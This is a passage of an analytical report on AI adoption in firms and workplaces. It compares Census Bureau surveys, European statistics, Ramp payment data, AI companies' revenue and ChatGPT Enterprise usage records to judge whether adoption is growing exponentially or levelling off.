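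The dip was probably little more than noise. Firms with at least 250 employees provide about 2 percent of BTOS answers, or some 440 per survey, so a true rate of 13 percent could easily come out anywhere between 10 and 16. Averaging six surveys narrows the margin to a little over one point either way, but the difference between two such averages has a wider margin than either average, so a fall of two points was close to what chance can produce. Apollo's analysts mistakenly read a trend into a few weeks of data, though they were not wrong to see a pause, since growth across all firms had also slowed in the second quarter of 2025, as Allen notes.

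### What happens when the question changes

Joining the series from before and after the November 2025 wording change gives a rise in reported AI use from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 24.6 percent in October 2026, or about 86 percent a year. No period with constant wording shows growth that fast. Allen calculates that the change raised the reported rate by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing, so comparisons of which industries are catching up are also unreliable across the break.

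The Bureau changed its wording again on October 19, 2026, after an executive order replaced the government's term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". It now asked whether the business used "Super Intelligence or SI", noted that this was formerly called AI, and gave new examples, such as virtual SI agents for customer service. Willison wondered whether the new term would confuse firms that had last seen the question 12 weeks earlier.

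The new wording seems to have made little difference. Kent Applied gives 24.2 percent for the two weeks to October 18, the first result under the new wording, and 25.0 percent for the two weeks to November 1. If growth had continued at its summer pace, the figures would have been about 24.9 and 25.4 percent. Both readings are a little lower, but surveys of this size are often off by that much. The figure for health care fell from 27.6 to 24.6 percent, but the 27.6 percent was unusually high, almost three points above the survey before it. Six surveys under the new wording would cover every panel and should show whether the change had a small effect.

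### Inside the firms that use AI

A yes-or-no question about AI use does not distinguish a firm that drafts advertisements with a chatbot from one that has rebuilt its operations around AI. The Bureau therefore added a longer set of questions to BTOS from November 2025 to February 2026. About 117,000 businesses replied, roughly one in ten of those that received the questionnaire. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyse the answers in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

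In survey data, 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function. Weighting firms by their number of workers raises the figure to 32 percent. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it was 50 to 60 percent.

Most of this use was narrow. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) or IT (41 percent). AI use was rarest in production, distribution and purchasing, the core operations of a factory or a shop. Workers mostly used generative AI for writing and editing, and 65 percent of firms limited it to three or fewer kinds of task. Two thirds of users said AI helped workers with their tasks without replacing or creating any. Of the firms that had handed tasks over to AI, 71 percent had handed over only a small number.

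AI reaches firms through both management decisions and individual employees. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent of firms used it in a business function. Some workers use AI before their firm adopts it, but some firms also adopted AI that their workers did not use.

Few firms seem to have reorganized much. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* covers the same questions for one state, where 19 percent of firms used AI. Most of those firms had made no operational changes to support it, and those that had mostly designed new workflows or trained their staff. This looks similar to the early use of electric motors, which saved little in factories that kept their old shafts. But most of the firms had probably used AI for only a year or two, so it may be too early to expect much reorganization.

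Among North Carolina businesses in the survey that did not plan to adopt AI, the most common reason was that it was "not applicable" to them, followed by a lack of knowledge about what it could do. The lack of knowledge fits the epidemic account of S-curves. A firm that answers "not applicable" has either found the benefit too small, as in the threshold account, or never looked closely enough to know. These two cases are hard to distinguish in a survey, because a firm that has never looked will not know what benefits it is missing.

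The Bureau also asked whether AI had changed a firm's total employment in the previous six months. According to Tabarrok, 2.8 percent reported an increase and 2.6 percent a decrease in the winter of 2023–24. Two years later the figures were 2.3 and 2.0 percent, and 95.7 percent reported no effect, although many more firms were using AI by then. The answers give the direction of any change but not its size, so a company that dismissed 5,000 people counts the same as one that left a single post vacant.

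Bonney and colleagues found that, among firms using AI, those that used it in more functions and spent more on adapting their operations tended to have better sales and were more likely to report cutting jobs. Use by individual workers was not significantly linked to job cuts after accounting for those two factors. The sales result fits the idea that gains require complementary investment, but it also fits the simpler explanation that successful firms have more money to spend on AI. A single round of questions cannot separate the two explanations because it does not show whether the investment or the better sales came first.

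### Firms' forecasts of their own use

Every BTOS questionnaire also asks whether the business expects to use AI in the next six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) working paper by Highfill and Samuels, compares these forecasts with what followed. Firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then faster than expected for a short period, and more recently at about the expected pace.

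According to figures from the paper reported by TechInformed, firms' plans in the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25 percent within six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent reported using it in the second quarter of 2026.

The BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports an average error within two percentage points. But under the old question, the national share rose by only about 1.6 points every six months, so a forecast of no change would have been about as accurate.

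Firms surveyed by the Census Bureau from December 2025 to early May 2026 underestimated how much their AI use would grow. In those surveys, 20 to 23 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and by November 1, 25 percent were. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) shows that when the Bureau's old question about AI use ended, 10 percent of firms used AI and 14 percent planned to within six months. That forecast cannot be tested fairly because the Bureau changed the question before the six months were up.

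If adoption were growing exponentially and managers expected steady gains, they would underestimate it by more each time. Their forecasts have been too high, too low, about right and then too low again, so they do not yet show that pattern.

### What executives report

The largest survey of managers, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), covers nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of the firms surveyed, 69 percent actively used AI, with higher rates among younger and more productive firms. This fits the argument that AI spreads partly through new firms, though young firms also tend to be in industries that suit AI.

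More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but the average was only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent. Employees expected it to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

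The executives' answers do not support a forecast of sudden change, since a productivity gain of 1.4 percent over three years is less than half a percent a year. Executives who use AI for 1.5 hours a week could well be among the people who, in Shumer's view, cannot see what is coming. Their answers about the past three years are harder to dismiss, because they know whether their own payroll has changed. They may miss small productivity gains, though, which few firms measure precisely.

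### Why the estimates run from 18 to 78 percent

Allen's note compares three surveys from the end of 2025, and it is the most careful attempt to explain the range.

| Survey | Who answers | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Firms | Share of firms using AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Share of workers using generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior leaders of firms | Share of the labour force at firms using AI | 78% |

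The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty gave a figure of 54 percent for large language models rather than all AI.

Allen thinks the survey results differ mainly because of what each survey counts. About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27 percent of workers. The 0.9 percent of firms with 250 or more employees employ 56 percent. Suppose that AI is used by 17 percent of firms with fewer than 50 employees, 25 percent of those with 50 to 99, 30 percent of those with 100 to 249 and 37 percent of the largest. Then 18 percent of firms use AI, but 30 percent of workers are at firms that use it. These rates are invented, but the resulting shares are close to the 18 and 32 percent in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

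Weighting therefore explains a large part of the gap between firms and workers, but far from all of the gap between 18 and 78 percent. If small firms kept their 17 percent rate, every firm with 50 or more employees would have to use AI for the weighted rate to reach 78 percent. But in BTOS, only about a third of the largest firms said they used AI last winter, so large firms must be answering the two surveys very differently.

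Allen suggests several reasons. BTOS first asked about serious use, and firms may still read its question that way. The person who fills in the form may not know what other departments do, and 10 to 11 percent of firms answer "do not know". Senior leaders know more about their firms, but they may also feel pressure to say they use AI.

Whether a question lists examples matters too. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) compares BTOS with the European Union's survey, which asks whether firms use any of eight named AI technologies for any purpose. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for some purpose as use it in production. The same ratio would have put use for any purpose among American firms at 34 percent in early 2025, but when the Bureau widened its question, the result was 17 percent. The economists suggest that fewer firms remember their AI use when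 asked one general question than when shown a list.

Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which nearly nine in ten organizations regularly use AI, but 36 percent of the respondents work at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. It also reports that 55.9 percent of firms that use the payments company Ramp pay for AI. These figures cover different groups, and none is the true adoption rate. A survey that misses half of all users can still help tell the growth curves apart if it misses the same half every time.

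### What workers report

The Real-Time Population Survey questions about 5,000 American adults every quarter through an online panel and weights the answers to match the official labour market survey. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report that 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. This is probably an underestimate, because people may not count AI built into other software.

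The St. Louis Fed's FRED database gives quarterly figures in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). The share rose from 35.1 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 37.4, 40.7, 43.4 and then 45.2 percent a year later, an increase of 29 percent. Quarterly growth fell from 9 to 7 to 4 percent over the last three quarters, which looks like the slowdown of a logistic curve. However, each round includes only about 3,500 workers, so the change between two rounds has a margin of error of more than two points, and the last increase was 1.8 points. The series also ends before the summer, when adoption by firms grew fastest.

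AI use differs greatly between occupations, and even among people who do the same work. Bick and colleagues combined four survey rounds and found that 79 percent of software developers used generative AI, against 11 percent of maids and 8 percent of receptionists. In most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of the workers used it, and no task had a usage rate above 70 percent. They call this "widespread but shallow" adoption. They also found that people who had used AI longer used it for more tasks, which suggests that people make a one-time effort to learn it and then apply it more widely. If that is right, workers should keep using AI for more tasks after the share of workers who use it has levelled off.

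The average time that users spend on AI at work has been flat since late 2024. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of all work hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. That is growth of roughly 30 percent a year, most of it from new users. At that rate, AI use would take about ten years to fill all working hours, compared with four if it doubled every year. The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily, but the flat hours per user do not support this. The time that people said AI saved them rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent of all work hours. Both measures depend on people's memory of how they spent their week.

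Far fewer workers use AI every day than use it at all. Allen reports that 41 percent of workers used generative AI in November 2025, and 12 percent used it every day. Gallup found in mid-2025 that 8 percent of workers used AI daily.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares generative AI with earlier technologies, using survey questions copied from those the government asked about computers from 1984 on. It tracks each technology from its first mass-market product, such as the IBM PC of 1981 or ChatGPT. At the same age, generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC. When use at home is also counted, it had spread faster than either the PC or the internet.

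Generative AI has spread at work about as fast as the PC did, which is less striking than its record pace at home. Employers had to buy a PC for each desk, whereas most office workers already had a computer that could run generative AI. That it spread no faster with so much less to install suggests that something other than equipment is holding workers back. The PC's productivity gains did not appear in the figures until the mid-1990s.

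### Europe

*Eurostat: Close to 9% of businesses in Bulgaria use AI* (The Sofia Globe, 2025) reports figures from the EU's statistics agency for firms with at least ten employees. The share using AI was 7.7 percent in 2021, 8.1 percent in 2023, 13.5 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025. Its growth rate was about 3 percent a year before ChatGPT became widely used, then 67 percent in 2024 and 48 percent in 2025. The slowdown in 2025 fits a logistic curve, but two yearly rates are too few to show a trend.

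National statistics offices have begun to publish 2026 figures for the share of firms using AI. In Germany the share grew 42 percent, from 26 to 37 percent, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Finland it grew 45 percent, rising 17 points to 55 percent, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). In Latvia it grew 52 percent, from 12.2 to 18.5 percent, according to the Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). These growth rates are close to the EU's 48 percent in 2025 and to the American average of about 49 percent a year since November 2025.

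Finland offers the most useful evidence on how far adoption can spread. The share of Finnish firms using AI grew by 45 percent from a starting point of 38 percent, which shows that use can keep spreading quickly well beyond the level most countries have reached. But 96 percent of firms in the leading sector, which includes publishing and IT services, already use AI, as do 83 percent of firms with at least 100 employees. These groups have almost no room left to grow by this measure, so further growth in the Finnish total has to come from smaller firms in other industries.

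### Which questions can separate the curves

Surveys that ask whether a firm uses AI can distinguish between growth curves if they are frequent and keep the same wording. BTOS has already detected a rise in the growth rate that an annual survey would have averaged into one figure. The question cannot yet show where adoption will level off, because growth is still speeding up, and it cannot show whether firms use AI deeply. Among Finland's largest firms, it will soon measure little further growth because nearly all of them will be using AI.

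Questions about how deeply firms use AI are better suited to the dispute but less common. The Bureau has asked about business functions and operational changes in only two rounds, two years apart, and changed the content in between. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025) explains that short, frequent surveys can follow rapid change early on an S-curve, while long ones can describe how firms use a technology but take more time to collect and publish. If the Bureau asked every year, in the same words, how many business functions use AI, a doubling in that number at typical firms would be visible within two rounds.

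The share of work hours assisted by AI is the most direct measure so far of how deeply workplaces use it. That share is growing much more slowly than the yearly doubling a sudden transformation would need, though the rate was measured over 18 months and growth could still speed up.

Researchers can't tell whether AI's benefits are delayed or absent by asking firms about jobs and productivity only once. They would need to survey the same firms repeatedly over several years to see whether early adopters outperform other firms, but the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) keeps each business in its sample for only one year.

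## What payment records and AI companies' revenue show

Survey answers depend on what people remember and how they read the question. Payment records avoid both problems, because a firm either paid for AI in a given month or did not. They also include amounts, so they can show how heavily firms use AI as well as how many use it. AI companies' revenue reflects the same transactions from the seller's side.

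### Whom the Ramp AI Index covers

The most detailed payment data come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to American businesses. Its AI Index covers more than 85,000 of them. It counts a firm as an adopter in any month in which the firm paid for an AI product or service by card, invoice or bank transfer, whether it spent $20 on a subscription or $2 million on a contract. Ramp identifies these payments from merchant names and from line items on receipts and bills.

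The index misses AI that firms use without paying for it separately. A clinic whose staff all use free chatbots counts as a non-adopter, as does a shop whose only AI is a feature of its accounting software. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out the second gap. The index therefore probably understates AI use among Ramp's customers.

Those customers, however, are ahead of most American firms. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, describes them as larger and faster-growing than the typical firm, and more open to new technology. Software startups make up less than a tenth of them, and the largest groups include professional services, health care, manufacturing and construction. Kharazian argues that other firms will eventually learn from these customers, so their behaviour shows where business is heading. That fits the epidemic account of diffusion, but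 it may not hold if some firms gain more from AI than others, as some farmers did from hybrid corn.

### How many firms pay for AI

In October 2026, 56.8 percent of firms in Ramp's index paid for AI, one point more than in September, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). That is more than twice the Census Bureau's figure of about 25 percent, and Ramp's mix of customers could explain much of the gap. But Ramp's share is growing more slowly. It rose 28 percent, from 43.8 percent in September 2025 to 55.9 percent a year later, while the Bureau's share grew at a yearly rate of about 60 percent between April and October. This is consistent with a logistic curve, on which the growth rate falls as the share rises.

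The share of firms paying for AI has stopped growing, at least for now, in the sector that adopted it earliest. In information, which includes software and publishing, 79.9 percent of firms paid for AI in September, almost exactly the August figure. That month the share rose by 1.9 points in construction, to 43.2 percent, and by 1.6 points in retail, to 49.9 percent. Accommodation and food had the lowest share, at 33 percent. Logistic growth would produce this pattern, although chance could explain part of such small monthly changes.

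Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* describes the share of businesses using AI as "rapidly approaching 100%". If the share paying for AI rose by one percentage point a month, it would take more than three and a half years to reach 100%. Ramp may have meant to include free tools, which its data does not cover.

The index has already appeared to level off once, only to rise again. In June 2025, *Corporate AI adoption may be leveling off, according to Ramp data* (Wiggers, 2025) reported that the share had stalled at 41 percent after nearly ten months of growth. At that point 49 percent of large businesses and 37 percent of small ones paid for AI. By September 2026 the figures were 66 and 50 percent. Some of the rise may come from changes in the index, because Ramp has since revised its methods and its sample has grown from about 30,000 firms to more than 85,000.

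### How much they spend

Ramp also publishes monthly AI spending per employee at firms that pay for AI. In this table, the October figures come from Kharazian and the July figures from PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026). The figures for the top groups are medians within each group.

| Firms that pay for AI | July 2026 | October 2026 | Growth over three months |
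|---|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $11.95 | $16.32 | 37% |
| Top tenth | about $650 | $801 | 23% |
| Top hundredth | about $7,400 | about $10,200 | 38% |

Kharazian calls growth at the median firm and in the top 10% "relatively sluggish". That is true in dollars, since the median firm added about $4 per employee while the top 1% added $2,800. But in percentage terms, the median firm's spending kept up with that of the heaviest spenders. This is one of the few signs in the payment data that AI use may be deepening exponentially in ordinary firms.

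The rise in median spending per employee is a weak sign so far. The median jumped 23 percent from July to August, much faster than in later months, so a change of method may account for part of the rise. From August to October it grew about 5 percent a month, a pace that would double it in about 14 months. The starting level is also very low, since $16.32 per employee is less than the price of one $20 subscription. The median firm would have to double its spending more than nine times to match today's top 1 percent of firms.

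Total AI spending in the index rose only 1.65 percent in October, or about 22 percent a year. It grew more slowly than spending per employee at either the median firm or the top 1 percent of firms. This can happen because the firms with the largest bills are not necessarily the ones that spend the most per employee.

Kharazian reports that 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. Most of these firms have venture capital backing and work in technology, finance or technical services. He sees this concentration as a risk for the AI companies because such similar firms are likely to cut back at the same time.

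Anthropic's accounts show similar concentration. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, reports that about 11,900 customers supplied 74 percent of the company's revenue in the year to September 2026, while some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Their share was 21 percent in the third quarter, which implies about 29 percent in the first half if they were the same five companies, so Anthropic's sales may be becoming slightly less concentrated.

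Payments may be more concentrated than use. Some of Anthropic's customers build its models into their own products, so a software company's large bill can cover work done at thousands of other firms. Ramp would record only the software company as a heavy buyer.

### Beyond engineering

In November 2026 Ramp began to publish AI spending by department. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the October spending that Ramp could classify, a smaller share than in the summer. Customer support's share rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October. All other departments together, from sales to legal, accounted for less than 15 percent.

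If classified spending was roughly level over those four months, spending on customer support doubled about once a month. That is fast enough for any comparison with an epidemic, and it happened outside the field where AI first took hold. But a small number of firms supply most of the money, so a few large companies could have produced most of the growth by switching on customer service chatbots. Kharazian says the growth has not matched that of engineering teams early in the year. He also expects chatbots to run on fast, cheap models, which would limit their effect on revenue even if they handled a great many conversations.

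### Price and quantity

In the autumn of 2026, the price of AI fell while use rose, so spending grew more slowly than use. AI companies charge heavy users by the *token*, a unit of text often a little shorter than a word. Kharazian reports that the average price of a million tokens fell by 21 percent in a month. In Ramp's weekly figures, spending on tokens rose by 8.9 percent and the number of tokens rose by 37.1 percent between the week ending September 25 and the week ending October 23. Dividing 1.089 by 1.371 gives 0.79, so each token cost about 21 percent less.

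A firm whose spending stayed flat over those weeks could therefore have used about 26 percent more tokens, so the slow growth in Ramp's total does not by itself mean that use is levelling off. At 37 percent a month, token use would grow more than fortyfold in a year, but two weeks of data cannot establish a trend. The token data come from a separate group of customers who track their token use with Ramp's software, and Ramp does not consider them representative.

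The average price can fall even if no company cuts its prices, because firms may switch to cheaper models or pay discounted rates more often. Anthropic's average in late October was $0.61 per million tokens. Its Sonnet 5.5 model has a list price of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, according to Sacra. Customers must have paid much lower rates on most of their tokens, probably because Anthropic charges less for text that a model has recently read. An agent that reads the same files 20 times uses far more tokens than one that reads them once, but it doesn't do 20 times the work. Useful work probably grew faster than spending and more slowly than the number of tokens.

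Firms also weigh the price of a better model against its benefit. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost about $10 per million tokens at its launch, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A month later, Fable 5 made up only 6 percent of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic, while Sol made up 25 percent of those they bought from OpenAI. PYMNTS quotes Kharazian as concluding that Fable 5 had revealed "a new upper bound" on what businesses would spend. This is evidence against the idea that use automatically rises with capability. But firms have not abandoned expensive models. In October, 69.5 percent of spending went to the two companies' leading models, up from 67.7 percent.

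*AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) predicts that cheaper models will threaten both companies' revenue growth. If that is right, revenue will become a worse measure of AI use, because it could stall while firms give AI more work.

### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's sales are the strongest evidence that spending on AI can grow exponentially. The company took in $4.6 billion in 2025, up from $386 million the year before and only $41 million in 2023, according to its IPO prospectus (S-1), as reported in IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Revenue therefore grew 9-fold in 2024 and 12-fold in 2025. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has also grown about tenfold a year since 2024. The similar growth rates fit the claim that use follows capability, at least in programming, where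 METR sets most of its tasks and engineering teams do most of the spending.

Tenfold growth a year is about 78 percent a quarter, compounded. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At that rate, revenue would grow about 4.6-fold in a year.

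The earlier quarters in this table come from the same filing, with some missing figures calculated by subtraction using Sacra's totals. The figure for the second quarter of 2025 comes from *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026).

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | The same rate over a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | | |
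| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% | 19-fold |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | 10-fold |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% | 4.7-fold |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | 29-fold |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | 36-fold |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | 4.6-fold |

Anthropic's revenue growth looks fairly steady over a full year but not from quarter to quarter. The growth rate fell in every quarter of 2025, as it would on a logistic curve. A logistic curve fitted to those four quarters levels off at about $3 billion a quarter, but Anthropic passed that level in the first quarter of 2026. Reading the slow third quarter of 2026 as the start of a plateau risks the same mistake.

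There are still reasons to take this slowdown more seriously than the earlier one. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, First Read* (2026) notes that the third quarter was the first to add fewer dollars than the quarter before, which did not happen at the end of 2025. More recent figures show even slower growth. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) puts annualized revenue, the current sales pace scaled up to a full year, at $65 billion at the end of July, and Sacra estimates $80 billion at the end of October. That is growth of 23 percent in three months, or about 2.3-fold a year.

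Few companies grow 23 percent in a year, let alone in a quarter. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was also 12 times as large as a year earlier, so year-over-year growth had not yet fallen below its earlier pace. Anthropic told investors that it does not expect revenue to keep growing "at comparable rates".

Most of the growth came from heavier use by existing customers. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning customers from a year earlier were now paying about nine times as much. They would account for roughly three quarters of the twelvefold rise. Usage fees make up 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue, so most of that revenue is for work the models did rather than licences that may go unused.

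### Why the third quarter slowed

If Anthropic's revenue had kept growing at 78 percent a quarter, it would have reached about $20.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, some $3.6 billion more than it did. Lower prices on new models and discounts in contracts reduced revenue by about $600 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That explains about a sixth of the shortfall, and without the price cuts revenue would have grown by about 52 percent.

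A shortage of computing capacity may explain some of the rest. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has at times wanted more computing capacity than cloud providers would sell it. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on capacity at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Anthropic therefore probably had more demand than it could serve cheaply. But a seller that cannot meet demand has little reason to offer discounts unless it fears losing customers to rivals, so a shortage is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

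The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz emphasizes the models themselves in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He writes that Anthropic's models did poorly for a while compared with its rivals', that users disliked several versions of Opus, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions concerns about how Fable handles customers' data, and claims that customers use less AI in the summer. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, but Sacra's estimate for October, the first month of that quarter, does not yet show this.

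New models clearly matter to Anthropic's sales. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of the company's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. This figure alone is weak evidence about growth, because many customers switch to the newest model and would otherwise have paid for the old one. Better evidence is that quarterly revenue growth rose from 48 to 132 percent after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which made agents much more useful. A jump like this would be expected if a better model raises the ceiling on use, and it means that a smooth curve of any kind describes the company's revenue poorly.

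### OpenAI and the division of the market

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below its internal target, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The poor reception of the GPT-6.2 model was part of the reason. OpenAI does not disclose how it calculates the figure, and companies variously scale up revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day.

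OpenAI's total revenue is also a poor measure of use at work, because much of it comes from consumers. The company says that its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, a pace that would mean 16-fold growth over a year. This is consistent with the flat total, because the flat period began only as the third quarter ended, and strong business sales could also have offset weaker sales elsewhere.

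Some of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic gain comes from firms switching from one to the other without using more AI. In Ramp's token data, Anthropic's share of spending rose from 51 to 60 percent in the four weeks to October 23, while OpenAI's fell from 44 to 35 percent. Both also face other rivals. The share of Ramp's customers paying SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, rose by 2.2 points in October to 6.3 percent, and Forlini reports that Google and Amazon have released well-received models since. Two flat months at OpenAI could therefore reflect competition more than a limit on demand.

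### An estimate for the whole market

Customers switching between sellers does not affect total spending across all of them. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a yearly report on AI in business, estimates that companies' spending on using AI rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $8.5 billion in 2024, $33 billion in 2025 and $177 billion by September 2026. Spending grew 5-fold, 3.9-fold and then 5.4-fold, so the yearly factor stayed near five while the total rose about a hundredfold. This is closer to steady exponential growth than any of the survey results.

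Menlo is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, so it gains if investors believe that growth will last. Its estimate also seems to compare an annualized pace for 2026 with a full-year total for 2025. Menlo says that the leading AI companies receive 69 percent of the spending, which would be about $122 billion. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and OpenAI can hardly have taken in more than $38 billion, so the $177 billion is probably an annualized pace. If Menlo's $33 billion for 2025 is that year's total, the comparison exaggerates growth, because the pace late in a year of rapid growth is well above the year's total. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is 15 times its revenue for all of 2025 and 12 times its annualized revenue in the same quarter of 2025. A similar correction would lower Menlo's 5.4-fold growth to about 4.5-fold.

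Even the corrected figure is far above the pace in Ramp's data for October, when spending rose at about 22 percent a year. The two are compatible because Menlo's figure covers a year that included the surge of early 2026, while Ramp's covers a single month after the surge had faded. Menlo also finds that coding tools and chatbots account for 76 percent of the $77 billion that companies spend on AI applications.

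### Reading workplace change from revenue

An AI company's revenue can rise or fall for reasons that mean very different things for workplaces. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of AI a quarter and, as in Ramp's sample, 1 percent of its customers provide 80 percent of that.

| What happens | New quarterly revenue | What changes in workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Customers worth $1 billion switch from a rival | $11 billion | Nothing in how much AI firms use |
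| Prices fall by 21 percent and every customer uses 27 percent more | $10 billion | Use rises everywhere |
| The heaviest 1 percent of customers double their use | $18 billion | A great deal, in very few firms |
| The other 99 percent double their use | $12 billion | Use doubles in almost every firm |

Shumer's forecast is about the last row. A doubling of AI use in nearly every workplace would raise revenue by only 20 percent, and Anthropic's 47 percent growth in a quarter could have come entirely from its heaviest users. Spending at the median firm, adjusted for falling token prices, would be a much better test of the forecast.

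AI companies' revenue can keep growing even after every firm uses AI, partly because a firm can run many agents without hiring anyone. Menlo reports that agents account for 80 percent of tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models.

Budgets still limit how far AI spending can grow. In September, AI took 5.8 percent of what Ramp's customers spent on everything except payroll, slightly less than in August. Four more doublings would bring that share to 92 percent. Anthropic's revenue was doubling about every five and a half months in the third quarter, and at that pace four doublings would take less than two years. Growth could continue beyond that only if firms' total budgets grew or if firms began to pay for AI with money that now goes to wages. Menlo estimates that 55 percent of AI spending in 2026 came from new budgets and the rest from money that firms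 had previously spent on software or labour.

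## What usage records show about AI inside firms

Payment records show what a firm spends on AI, but not which employees use it or for what. The companies that run the models can see both, because every request passes through their servers. OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies of their usage logs, which cover only each company's own products and customers.

### Sevenfold growth in nine months

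The most detailed study, *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), uses records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organizations. It counts weekly messages, active users and tokens at organizations that adopted the product between January 2024 and March 2026. All five researchers work for OpenAI or did the research as its paid contractors.

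Between June 2025 and March 2026, the number of tokens that OpenAI's models wrote for these organizations rose about sevenfold. Among organizations that were already customers in June 2025, it rose nearly fourfold, so about half of the growth came from existing customers. Their use doubled roughly every four and a half months, and nearly all of the growth came from ChatGPT rather than Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

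This is far faster than the growth in the share of work hours in which Americans use AI, which is roughly 30 percent a year based on the FRED Blog's figures. Both can be true because tokens increase when more employees use ChatGPT and when each of them asks more, but also when the model writes longer answers to the same questions, which takes none of the employee's time. Tokens therefore probably overstate the growth in work that firms give to AI, and hours may understate it.

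Growth sped up in early 2026 among all customers at once, regardless of when they had adopted AI. If firms were only learning at their own pace, those that adopted in 2024 should have sped up before those that adopted in 2025. Chatterji and colleagues infer that something affected all customers at the same time. One possible cause is a better product, and Anthropic's revenue surged in the same months. This supports the argument that new models increase how much firms can use AI. But the figures are totals, and a small number of very heavy users could account for much of the growth, as they do in Ramp's payment data.

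### Which firms buy it and who uses it

Chatterji and colleagues matched ChatGPT accounts to the financial records of American public companies. In 2024 the median adopter had 2,934 workers and $2.3 billion in revenue, while the median non-adopter had 424 workers and $210 million. Companies in the top 5 percent by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely than the rest to adopt in a given year, but larger adopters used ChatGPT less per employee than smaller ones.

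Adopters had also previously spent more per employee on research and on administration, sales and management. Economists use such spending as a rough measure of how well a firm can organize new work. This fits the threshold account of S-curves, in which some firms adopt first because they have already paid for much of what the technology needs. The link with administrative spending was weaker, and not statistically significant, outside technology and other research-heavy industries. Some firms counted as non-adopters may use a rival provider's AI.

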